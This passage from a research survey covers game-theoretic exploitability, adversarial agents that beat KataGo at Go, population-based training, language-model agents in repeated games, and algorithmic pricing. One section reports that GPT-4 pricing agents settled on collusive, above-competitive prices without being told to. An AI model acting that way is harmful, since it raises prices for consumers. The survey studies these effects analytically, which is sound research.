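In a game with many moves, a program finds the best reply to a frozen policy by working backwards from the end. If the replying player can't see everything, the program weights each possible position by how likely it is under the frozen policy. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in 30 to 90 seconds for games with millions of distinguishable situations.

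Go has about $10^{172}$ positions, so calculating an agent's exploitability exactly is impossible. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues proposed training an opponent against the frozen agent instead. *NashPG* (2025) uses exact calculation for two small poker games and a newly trained opponent for larger games.

A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If training against the rock-heavy policy produced an opponent that plays paper 60 percent of the time and rock otherwise, it would earn 0.15, less than the true figure of 0.25. An opponent that got stuck on rock would earn nothing, which would make the policy look unexploitable.

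### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. They could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. They trained an adversary in games against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak versions, then stronger ones, and used only the adversary's own moves as training data.

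Their first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

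Training this "cyclic" adversary took about 14 percent of KataGo's training budget, and it lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The first was the addition of cyclic positions to KataGo's training, which its developer had already made. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table includes one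 result from FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*, for 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
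| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network was already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The two results for the nine-round defence come from different adversaries, and the adversary that won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. The defences therefore made attacks harder, but a new adversary beat every defended program at some superhuman or near-superhuman setting.

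These win rates give lower bounds on exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a perfect player who takes each colour half the time averages at least 0 against any opponent. If the adversary also splits the colours evenly, a win rate of 97 percent means an exploitability of at least 0.94, where the maximum is 1. A rate of 56 percent gives a bound of only 0.12, and a rate below half gives no useful bound, because even a perfect player might lose every game with the weaker colour. The games themselves are more informative in those cases, since the defended programs still lost rings of stones that human players would find easy to save.

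### What Go shows about self-play

Go has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Both players see the whole board, and rules against repeating a position ensure that the game ends, so working backwards from the final positions gives a best move in every position. Because this equilibrium doesn't require randomising over networks, the existence problems of the earlier sections don't arise, and KataGo's weakness is a failure to learn good play.

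Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A network that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter positions that neither copy plays towards, so its misjudgement of rings can go uncorrected. This resembles the self-confirming equilibria of the sixth section, in which false beliefs persist because play never produces evidence against them. But they suspect self-play mainly because they ruled out the convolutional network as the cause, and training on cyclic positions did not remove the weakness.

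A later comparison suggests that Go networks can have this weakness without being trained by self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million human games. An adversary's estimated success rate was 70 percent against the purely convolutional network and 24 percent against the one that also contained transformer blocks. However, the test used 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is much easier than defending against a new one.

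The gap between ordinary and worst-case strength was still visible in 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start. In August, the former champion Ke Jie claimed that deliberately foolish play can beat the best programs even if the human gives them nine stones, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He made the claim on a livestream and not in a controlled test, but it matches what the expert on Wang's team had done.

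### Growing a population of networks

Tseng and colleagues suggest that policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, might find weaknesses like the cyclic one and train them away. PSRO keeps every network it trains:

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play every policy of player 1 against every policy of player 2, and record the average results in a table.
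3. Treat the table as a small game, in which each player's only choice is which of its policies to use, and compute a mixed equilibrium of that game.
4. For each player, train a new network against the other player's equilibrium mixture. One frozen opponent is drawn at random before each game and plays it to the end.
5. Add the new networks to the population and return to step 2. Stop when the new networks no longer gain anything.

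In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", which joins the population. When the players can choose only rock or paper, both choose paper at equilibrium, so the best response is "always scissors". Once all three are in the population, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time, and no new policy gains anything. Exploitability is 1 for the first two populations and 0 for the third, so it need not fall steadily as the population grows.

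PSRO's final policy is a lottery over whole networks, as in the section on limited agents, so it can randomise even if every network in the population is deterministic.

If the game is finite and every best response is exact, the mixtures approach a Nash equilibrium. In practice, step 4 uses reinforcement learning, which may miss the best response. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) splits total exploitability into what the policies already in the population can gain and the extra that undiscovered policies could gain. When the population contains only rock and paper, the first part is 0, because paper is an equilibrium of the game restricted to those two strategies. All the exploitability comes from scissors, which is not yet in the population. So when a PSRO run stops finding improvements, this shows only that its training method can't find any.

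Each round also requires training at least one network almost from scratch, and the method can take very many rounds. This would require a lot of computing power in Go, where Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much to find attacks as to train the defence.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues compared PSRO with six other algorithms by computing exact exploitability. They used a version of liar's dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice, and four board games in which neither player sees the other's moves. Two are based on tic-tac-toe and two on Hex, where each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

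Three of the algorithms adapt older methods with equilibrium guarantees:

- **NFSP** uses fictitious play, where each new policy is a best response to the average of the earlier ones.
- **PSRO** uses the loop above.
- **ESCHER** uses counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces regret separately at each decision point.

Another, R-NaD, pulls the policy towards a reference policy that changes during training. The remaining three, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), are general policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to favour actions that bring higher rewards.

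For each game and algorithm, 50 combinations of settings were tried with three random seeds each, and the best five were then run with ten new seeds each. In total there were 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps. The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was much more exploitable in every game, and PSRO was in most.

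The next table gives figures for two of the games. A player who loses every game has an exploitability of 1. The MMD figures are approximate values from a run used to check the code against earlier published results.

| | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, median setting | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, best tenth of settings | 0.79 or less | 0.75 or less |
| MMD | 0.14 | 0.20 |
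| Solver that stores every decision separately | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

MMD did much better than PSRO, but it was still more than a hundred times further from equilibrium than the solver, which uses no neural network. PSRO did notably well only in ordinary Dark Hex, where it reached an exact equilibrium under several settings with some seeds. In that game the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins.

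### Why regularised policy gradients did well

MMD updates a policy $\pi_t$ by choosing the new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the current value of action $a$. The first penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\rho$, usually the even mixture, and the second limits the size of the step.

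Suppose the rock-heavy policy plays against a copy of itself. An exact best response is "always paper", which has an exploitability of 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 1$, MMD moves only to 47 percent rock, 32 percent paper and 21 percent scissors, and exploitability stays at about 0.25. Near the even mixture, each further update shrinks the remaining error by about 4 percent, whereas without the first penalty the error would grow by about 15 percent per update.

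PPO and PPG have similar components, namely a bonus for randomness and a limit on each update. Rudolph and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underrated these methods because they set the bonus too low. The best values in their runs were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use 0 to 0.01 by default. Some theory also supports the approach. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy gradient method can reach a regularised equilibrium in self-play, though the guarantee covers the best policy found during training, not necessarily the last.

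The rival methods lose much of their theoretical advantage when networks replace exact calculations. Fictitious play and PSRO have to solve a whole learning problem in every round, so a fixed budget allows few rounds. Giving each PSRO network up to 20 times as many training games did not help, and exploitability rose in the best tenth of settings. Methods based on counterfactual regret rely on either very noisy estimates or uniformly random exploration, which may rarely reach the important positions.

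Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are similar, longer runs might change the ranking, and they tested the original versions of NFSP and PSRO. Newer variants, such as the one in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), might do better.

### Strong play and low exploitability

Developers of agents for large games usually report match results. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game with hidden information, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), won by a large margin against the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

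Such results show that an agent is strong against the opponents it played. They don't put an upper limit on how exploitable it is, because those opponents may not have looked for its weaknesses, or may not have had enough games to find them. KataGo also had an excellent record before anyone trained an adversary against it.

An agent with an exploitability of 0.01 loses at most 0.01 per game on average to any opponent when the players alternate seats. But low exploitability doesn't guarantee large wins against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture only breaks even against the rock-heavy policy, while "always paper" earns 1/4 per round, though it is as exploitable as a policy can be.

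### Games that are not zero-sum

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, and whatever an opponent gains, the player loses. One policy can therefore be scored on its own. Neither fact holds in general. In the driving game of the fifth section, each driver earns 1 if both choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. The best response to "always left" is to drive on the left too, which helps both drivers. The responding driver then earns 1, the same as in the equilibrium where both drive on the left, but 1/2 more than in the equilibrium where both choose at random. The exploitability of "always left" would therefore depend on which equilibrium we compared against.

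*ApproxED* (2023) defines exploitability as how much players can gain by changing only their own strategies, a definition that still works here. The score applies to a whole strategy profile and is zero exactly when that profile is a Nash equilibrium. A developer can't use it to predict how an agent will do with a new partner. Two drivers trained together to keep left have a score of zero, and so do two trained to keep right. If a driver from one pair meets a driver from the other, both earn nothing, and either could gain 1 by switching sides.

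## Experiments with language-model agents

The game-playing agents in the previous section learned each game by playing it, often millions of times. A language model's weights are usually fixed during play, and most of its information about games comes from text. It can then learn about its opponent only from the record of play in its prompt, a process called in-context learning. Most experiments work this way, so they test how a finished model behaves. A few others train the model, or a small network that steers it, on the results of games to see what behaviour the training leads to.

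### Ready-made models in repeated games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models in ten-round games with two actions per player. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They did badly in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its preferred option, although taking turns would be a natural solution. Coordination improved with social chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own.

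Chanwoo Park and colleagues measured regret instead. In 2024 they reported that language models often had low regret, but that GPT-4 did not in some simple cases. Low regret in a short experiment is a weaker result than the vanishing regret in the theorems of the seventh section, which must hold over any number of rounds and against any opponent.

In 2025, Richard Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations of agents using those strategies. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which model wrote them. A complete strategy is more informative than a record of moves because a researcher can compute a best response to it, including after events that never happened in play.

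Developers have since replaced the models in these studies. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) report that GPT-4 Turbo, the top model in a 2024 test of strategic reasoning, scored only 33 percent better than guessing. They warn that such findings may not hold for later models.

### Five games with Qwen 3.5

Kang (2026) ran a newer and longer experiment in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, the source of the fifth section's theorem about agents that sample from their beliefs. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other without exchanging messages. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and from round 200 on, each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times.

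| Game | Equilibrium of a single round | Cooperative target | Punishment for departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Both choose the same option | Always the same option, or taking turns | None needed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate | Three rounds of defection |
| Promotions (two sellers) | Both run a promotion | Sellers take turns promoting | Two rounds of price war |
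| Samaritan (helper and recipient) | Helper helps, recipient shirks | Helper helps, recipient works | No more help |
| Lemons (seller and buyer) | Low quality, no purchase | High quality, purchase | Three rounds of low quality or no purchase |

Kang compared three ways of choosing actions. In direct choice, the model sees the rules, the history and a list of possible strategies, then names an action. Kang switched off the model's usual step-by-step reasoning for this method. The second method is the social chain of thought of Akata and colleagues. The third, strategy sampling, works as follows:

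1. The model names the strategy on the list that its opponent seems to be using.
2. A program simulates future rounds between that strategy and each strategy the agent could use itself.
3. The program takes the next action of whichever strategy earned the most. In the following round, the process starts again.

Kang scored rounds 190 to 200, for a total of 220 rounds per game and method. A lenient score counted every round in which the two actions matched either an equilibrium of the single-round game or the cooperative target. When the agents knew the payoffs, all three methods scored 100 percent in every game, except that direct choice scored 0 in the lemons game.

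A high lenient score is easy to get. In each game with two actions per player, two of the four possible outcomes pass, so players who chose at random would average 50 percent. In the Samaritan game, the two passing outcomes are those in which the helper helps, whatever the recipient does. The score also depends only on actions, so the cooperators in the sixth section who would never retaliate would score 100 percent, although they are not in a Nash equilibrium.

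In a second experiment, Kang described the cooperative target in the prompt and told the agent to strongly expect the other player to follow it. Rounds now counted only if they matched the target. Direct choice and social chain of thought scored 0 percent in all five games. Strategy sampling scored 100 percent in three games and 99.5 percent in the other two (one mismatch in 220 rounds).

In a third experiment, the agents no longer saw the payoff table, and each observed only its own payoffs, with random noise added. The results table gives the lenient score, then the percentage of rounds that matched the target.

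| Game | Direct choice | Social chain of thought | Strategy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 0 | 100 / 15.0 | 100 / 72.7 |
| Promotions | 100 / 0 | 70.9 / 3.6 | 100 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 69.1 / 5.0 | 60.0 / 4.5 | 90.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 94.5 / 10.0 | 100 / 5.0 | 100 / 75.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy-sampling agents always played one of the two accepted outcomes, mutual cooperation or mutual defection. They cooperated in 72.7 percent of rounds, so both defected in the other 27.3 percent.

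Reaching the target can leave one player worse off. In the Samaritan game, the recipient earns −1 per round on the target path but 0 in the single-round equilibrium. The recipient keeps working only because it would earn −2 per round if the helper stopped helping.

### What the model contributed

Kang concludes that ready-made models can sustain cooperative equilibria if they infer the other player's strategy and evaluate long-term plans. But in strategy sampling, the program evaluates the plans and picks the action. In the third experiment, a formula also estimates the payoffs. The model only has to name a strategy, and in the second and third experiments the prompt stated which one to expect. Kang's software can also choose the strategy by formula, without using the model, so comparing the two versions would show how much the model adds.

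The other two methods were also at a disadvantage. In social chain of thought, the prompt tells the model to predict the opponent's next move, compare the outcomes of its own possible actions, and choose the better one. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −5 against a defector. A model that makes this comparison correctly for the current round always defects. The method's score of 0 in the second experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether Qwen can plan ahead. A fairer comparison would let the model reason as it normally does, without telling it to base its choice on a predicted move.

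### Whether the tests check the theorem's assumptions

The theorem requires each agent's list to contain the opponent's true strategy, and the evidence to rule out every other strategy that would call for a different response. Kang designed the lists to meet the second condition by including only distinct, deterministic strategies, with each wrong one eventually predicting an action that the opponent doesn't take. Such a list can't contain both the cooperative target and "always cooperate", because mutual cooperation would never distinguish them. If the model named "always cooperate" as the opponent's strategy, the program would defect. Kang claims to have met the condition only for a short list, and notes that the list used in the simulated rounds may be longer.

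Three other features of the experiment do not fit the theorem. First, the opponent samples a strategy every round, and this rule is not on the list, as the fifth section explained. Second, the theorem assumes that an agent carries out the plan it has chosen, while Kang's program makes a new plan every round. Third, Kang's prompt tells the model that the opponent may have changed strategy and that recent rounds should count for more. A Bayesian who believes that the opponent follows one fixed rule would have no reason to discount earlier rounds.

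All five games also have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, so the experiment leaves out games like matching pennies, where the theory implies that learning to predict an opponent is hardest. High scores in the five games are evidence that the combined system can follow a cooperative path when both agents expect it, but they do not test the convergence theorem.

### Stated beliefs and actual choices

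In strategy sampling, the program always acts on the belief that the model states, but a model that chooses its own actions may not. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) examines this with medical decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease, but recommends treatment for only half of them. If the 30 percent estimate reflects all the information the model has, the disease should be equally common in both halves. If 40 percent of the treated patients have it and only 20 percent of the others do, the model's choices use information that its stated probability leaves out.

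Yamin and colleagues found such a gap. The models' actions revealed information about the diagnosis that their stated beliefs did not. Yamin and colleagues also proved that no test based only on a model's outputs can be stricter than their conditions, because any model that meets them behaves exactly as some nearly rational agent who really held the stated beliefs would.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a closer match between beliefs and choices. Models estimated their chance of succeeding at tasks and made decisions about contracts that were approximately rational given those estimates. The standard was lenient, since it allowed for any attitude to risk. If success earns 1 and failure loses 1, a model that accepts every contract with at least a 50 percent chance of success counts as rational, and so does a more cautious model that requires 80 percent.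 The two findings are compatible, because a model's choices can broadly follow its stated probabilities and still depend on other things.

Neither test involved an opponent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify or mislead each other. A public statement of belief is also a move in this game, since a werewolf gains by casting suspicion on an innocent player. Researchers who want to know what a model believes therefore have to ask it privately.

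Hadfield and Koh note that there is little research on whether AI systems have stable beliefs, how they update them, or what they believe about others' beliefs. This makes failures to reach equilibrium hard to diagnose. When a model chooses badly, it may have a wrong belief about its opponent or may be responding badly to a correct one. Researchers can use the model's stated belief to tell which happened only if the model acts on that belief.

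### Language models that set prices

In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave language models the kind of pricing problem that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

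How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on the wording of the prompt. They were lower when the prompt pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but still above the competitive level. Further tests suggested that the agents' concern about price wars helped keep prices high. A seemingly harmless sentence in a language model's prompt can change the outcome much as adjusting the exploration rate or step size can in Q-learning, and a regulator reading the prompt might not notice it.

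Later work extends these findings to other markets. Kang cites a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues as further evidence that language models collude, and that the result depends on wording and on whether the models can communicate. Kang's promotions game is also a pricing game. A seller who promotes alone earns 4 while the other loses 1, so taking turns earns each seller 1.5 per round on average. In the single-round equilibrium, both promote and earn nothing. The "cooperation" that strategy sampling achieved in every scored round of the second experiment is therefore collusion between sellers. The relevant setting in Kang's software is named "collusive mode".

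As with Q-learning, high prices alone do not show that the agents are in equilibrium. Testing for equilibrium by freezing one agent and searching for a better response to it is harder with a language model, because the model's behaviour can depend on everything in its prompt, including notes it wrote in earlier rounds.

### Training models in games

Marissa Weis and colleagues published a study in 2026 that connects in-context learning with the opponent-aware methods of the eighth section. They used reinforcement learning to train sequence models, the general type of network behind language models, against a varied mix of partners. The models learned to infer during play what kind of partner they faced and adapt to it. A partner that anticipates this adaptation can exploit it. When these models played each other, each tried to shape the other's behaviour, and this mutual pressure led them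 to cooperate.

Unlike LOLA, this method does not require an agent to know its partner's payoffs or learning rule, but it depends on the mix of training partners. An agent trained only against copies of itself would gain little from learning to recognise different kinds of partner.

Other researchers use self-play to improve language models' general abilities. A 2025 project called SPIRAL trained a small Qwen model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game, and reported better results on mathematics problems. This is evidence that the training was useful, but not that the model reached an equilibrium. Kuhn poker has only 12 distinguishable decision points, so a researcher could compute the trained model's exploitability in that game exactly and compare it with the untrained model's.

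Kang is sceptical of methods that depend on all agents being trained the same way, because independent and competing developers are unlikely to agree on shared training. An agent that cooperates only with partners trained the same way may do badly against other agents.

### ECON: an equilibrium between temperature settings

Some developers design groups of language models to solve problems together by reaching an equilibrium. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ECON, in which a coordinator model sends a question and a suggested approach to several other models. These models answer without seeing each other's answers, and the coordinator combines the results.

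The weights of the language models stay fixed. Each answering model has a small "belief network" that takes the model's history as input and sets the agent's action, which consists of a temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and a penalty for repetition. ECON is designed to reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent best responds given its private information and its beliefs about the others. Here, this means that no agent could raise its expected reward by changing how it sets its temperature and repetition penalty. The answers need not be the best that the models could give.

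The first of the three conditions in ECON's existence theorem is that strategy sets are compact and convex. The set of actions meets this condition because each action is a pair of numbers between fixed limits, so the set is a rectangle. But a strategy assigns a pair of numbers to every possible history, and the strategies that one network can produce need not form a convex set. The one-weight network in the second section shows why, and ECON also passes its network's outputs through a sigmoid, which is nonlinear.

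The second condition, that payoffs are continuous, is plausible. Although a correct answer may score 1 and a wrong one 0, a slight change in temperature changes the probability of each answer only slightly, so the expected score does not jump.

The third condition is that each agent's expected payoff is quasi-concave in its own action, meaning that for any payoff level, the actions that earn at least that much form a convex set. Xie and colleagues state that their reward design guarantees this. The reward combines the answer's similarity to the coordinator's final output, its score on the task and its contribution to the group's solution. All three depend on the text the model produces, and the relationship between temperature and text can be irregular.

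Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the usual correct answer with probability 0.6, a tempting wrong answer with probability 0.39, and each of 100 unusual but correct answers with probability 0.0001. Its expected score is 0.61. At a temperature of 0.5, the usual answer becomes more likely and the score rises to 0.70. At a temperature of 2, the unusual answers become much more common and the score rises to 0.74. Temperatures of 0.5 and 2 therefore both earn at least 0.70, but a temperature of 1, which lies between them, does not. This violates the condition.

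If agents drew their settings at random, the third condition would be unnecessary, because Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium without it. But ECON's belief network outputs a single pair of numbers for each history, so the theorem does not establish that ECON's networks have an equilibrium. They may still have one, especially since the agents' rewards largely agree. Bowling and Veloso proved that agents with identical payoffs and compact policy sets always have a restricted equilibrium.

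The paper also claims that ECON's total regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps $T$. The proof outline assumes that the error in the agents' value estimates and the shortfall of their policies at step $t$ are each at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{t}$. Summing these terms gives the $\sqrt{T}$ bound. The bound therefore depends on the agents' policies improving at the assumed rate, which is hard to guarantee when neural networks estimate the values.

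The experiments measured performance and token use, not whether the agents had reached an equilibrium. Across six benchmarks of reasoning and planning, ECON did 11.2 percent better on average than other multi-agent methods, and it used 21.4 percent fewer tokens than three rounds of debate. Well-chosen temperatures could produce such gains whether or not the system is in equilibrium. Testing for equilibrium directly would take little computation, because each agent controls only two numbers. A researcher could hold the other agents fixed, try 100 combinations of settings for one agent on each question, and check whether its reward rises.

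### DICE: choosing one equilibrium

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different limitation of ECON. Even if equilibria exist, there may be several, and nothing in the system determines which one the agents will use. One agent may divide a problem into parts while another prepares to debate all of it. Either approach would work if both agents used it, but the combination does not. The paper suggests that this helps explain why groups of models often fail to beat one strong model that generates several answers and keeps the best.

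Like the regularised methods in the previous section, DICE rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their choices. The amount can differ between agents and situations. Its target is a form of the quantal response equilibrium from the eighth section. If the reward for randomness is strong enough compared with the agents' influence on each other, this equilibrium is unique and the paper's learning rule converges to it at a linear rate.

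Randomness in agents' choices can make the equilibrium unique, but it can also keep the agents from coordinating reliably. Suppose two agents choose between conventions A and B, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each chooses a convention with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is its expected payoff and a larger $\tau$ makes the choice more random. At $\tau = 0.25$ there are three equilibria: both choose A 98 percent of the time, both choose B 98 percent of the time, or both choose evenly. Above $\tau = 0.5$ only the even choice remains, and the agents match half the time. If matching on A is worth 1.2 instead, the unique equilibrium at $\tau = 0.6$ has both choosing A 74 percent of the time, and they match in 62 percent of rounds.

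Agents in real systems can have different roles, which may make one convention clearly better and reduce this drawback. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition for uniqueness can be too strict for systems as large as language models, and treat it mainly as a design principle. They use it to derive measures of stability, which they report alongside accuracy and cost.

The method has two versions. One adjusts prompt settings for fixed models, and the other also trains a small share of the models' weights. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first improved on comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points and the second by 8.5. These gains show that the method is useful for the tasks but, as with ECON, evidence of equilibrium would require changing one agent's behaviour while holding the others fixed.

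### Familiar games, wording and copies

Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learn from economics textbooks and articles. A model that defects in the prisoner's dilemma may be recalling the standard answer instead of working it out. Kang labelled the actions J and F and varied their order, which makes the game harder to recognise, but the prompt templates also include the game's name. Games with random payoffs, like those of Galla and Farmer, would better test whether a model works out its answer, because no textbook contains it.

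Details of the set-up can change the result substantially. In Kang's lemons game, direct choice had a lenient score of 0 when the agents knew the payoffs, but 94.5 percent when they had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards and the prompt named a target strategy. An agent that understood the game should not do better without the payoff table, so the score probably reflects the prompt's effect on the model as much as the model's strategic ability.

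The length of a game affects what counts as equilibrium. If both players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, every equilibrium has them defecting in all ten, so agents that cooperate in such an experiment are departing from equilibrium. Kang's random ending avoids this problem. Kang also planned a comparison with fixed-length games, but the main results tables do not include it. That comparison would show whether the agents cooperate because of future rounds or simply because the prompt describes cooperation.

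Finally, all of Kang's runs paired two copies of the same model, although the paper's aim is to predict what happens among independently developed agents. Copies are likely to interpret a prompt in the same way and make the same mistakes. They may cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, as in the sixth section, and this reason does not apply when they play a different model. Kang also gave the copies matching expectations. A harder test would pair different models, or lead one agent in the battle of the sexes to expect turn-taking and the other to expect the same option every time.

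## Observations of deployed learning systems

In the previous section's experiments, researchers set the payoffs and could read every prompt. Outside observers of a real market usually see only prices. The costs and sales that determine payoffs are private, as are the pricing programs and their predictions about rivals. Outsiders often can't tell which firms use such programs. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) tracks the spread of AI pricing through job advertisements that ask for the relevant skills.

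A high price is therefore hard to interpret. It may come from the threat of a price war or too little exploration, both discussed in the eighth section, or from fixed rules that nobody has checked. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) describes an extreme case of fixed rules on Amazon. One seller set the price of a book at 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate, a price of $100 would reach the peak of nearly $24 million in 52 rounds. Neither program was learning, and this was not an equilibrium, since either seller could have gained by asking a price that someone would pay.

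### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method and main figures in a summary with the same title. The software's suppliers say it trains on past prices, sales and costs, keeps updating as new results arrive, and mostly runs without human intervention. This suggests that the programs probably learn, but the researchers had to rely on the suppliers' descriptions.

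They also had to work out which stations used the software. They tracked four markers for each station: the number of price changes per day, the speed of its responses to competitors, its sensitivity to crude oil prices, and its sensitivity to local weather. They used a standard statistical test to find the week in which each marker changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, and about 20 percent of stations qualified. Some may have qualified by coincidence, but coincidences would be spread throughout the period, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the new software.

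Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because managers may buy the software when they expect business to improve, and margins would then rise after adoption even if the software did nothing. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for whether its headquarters had decided to support the software. Such a decision makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The method would fail if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time.

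On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The margin is the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost, so a station with a margin of 8 cents per litre before adoption would have a margin of 9.2 cents after it.

The effect depended on competition:

- Stations with no local competitor saw no increase.
- In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted.
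- Where every station did adopt, margins were almost 40 percent higher than in similar markets where none had.

The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites 28 percent for markets with two stations, a figure from an earlier draft.

The evidence on timing is weaker. econlife (2020), a blog that discussed an early draft, reports the researchers' hypothesis that the programs took about a year to learn to collude. A delay would fit learning better than a fixed rule for matching price cuts, which should work as soon as a station turns it on. But a supplier could also have spent that year adjusting a fixed rule.

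### What else could explain the petrol margins

Better demand forecasts, or better ways to charge customers different prices, could raise margins without affecting competition. But they should also raise margins at a station without competitors, so the lack of any effect there is evidence against these explanations. The same comparison makes a brand-wide price rise a less likely explanation.

Stations in markets where everyone had adopted also became more likely to cut their own prices immediately when a competitor did, but their responses to price increases did not change. Fast matching can be enough to keep prices high, as the market from the eighth section shows. If both firms charge 1.70 and one cuts to 1.57, that firm earns 0.321 per period until the rival matches the cut and 0.262 afterwards, compared with 0.304 if it had left its price alone. The cut therefore reduces the firm's profit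 if the rival matches it within about the first 70 percent of the period.

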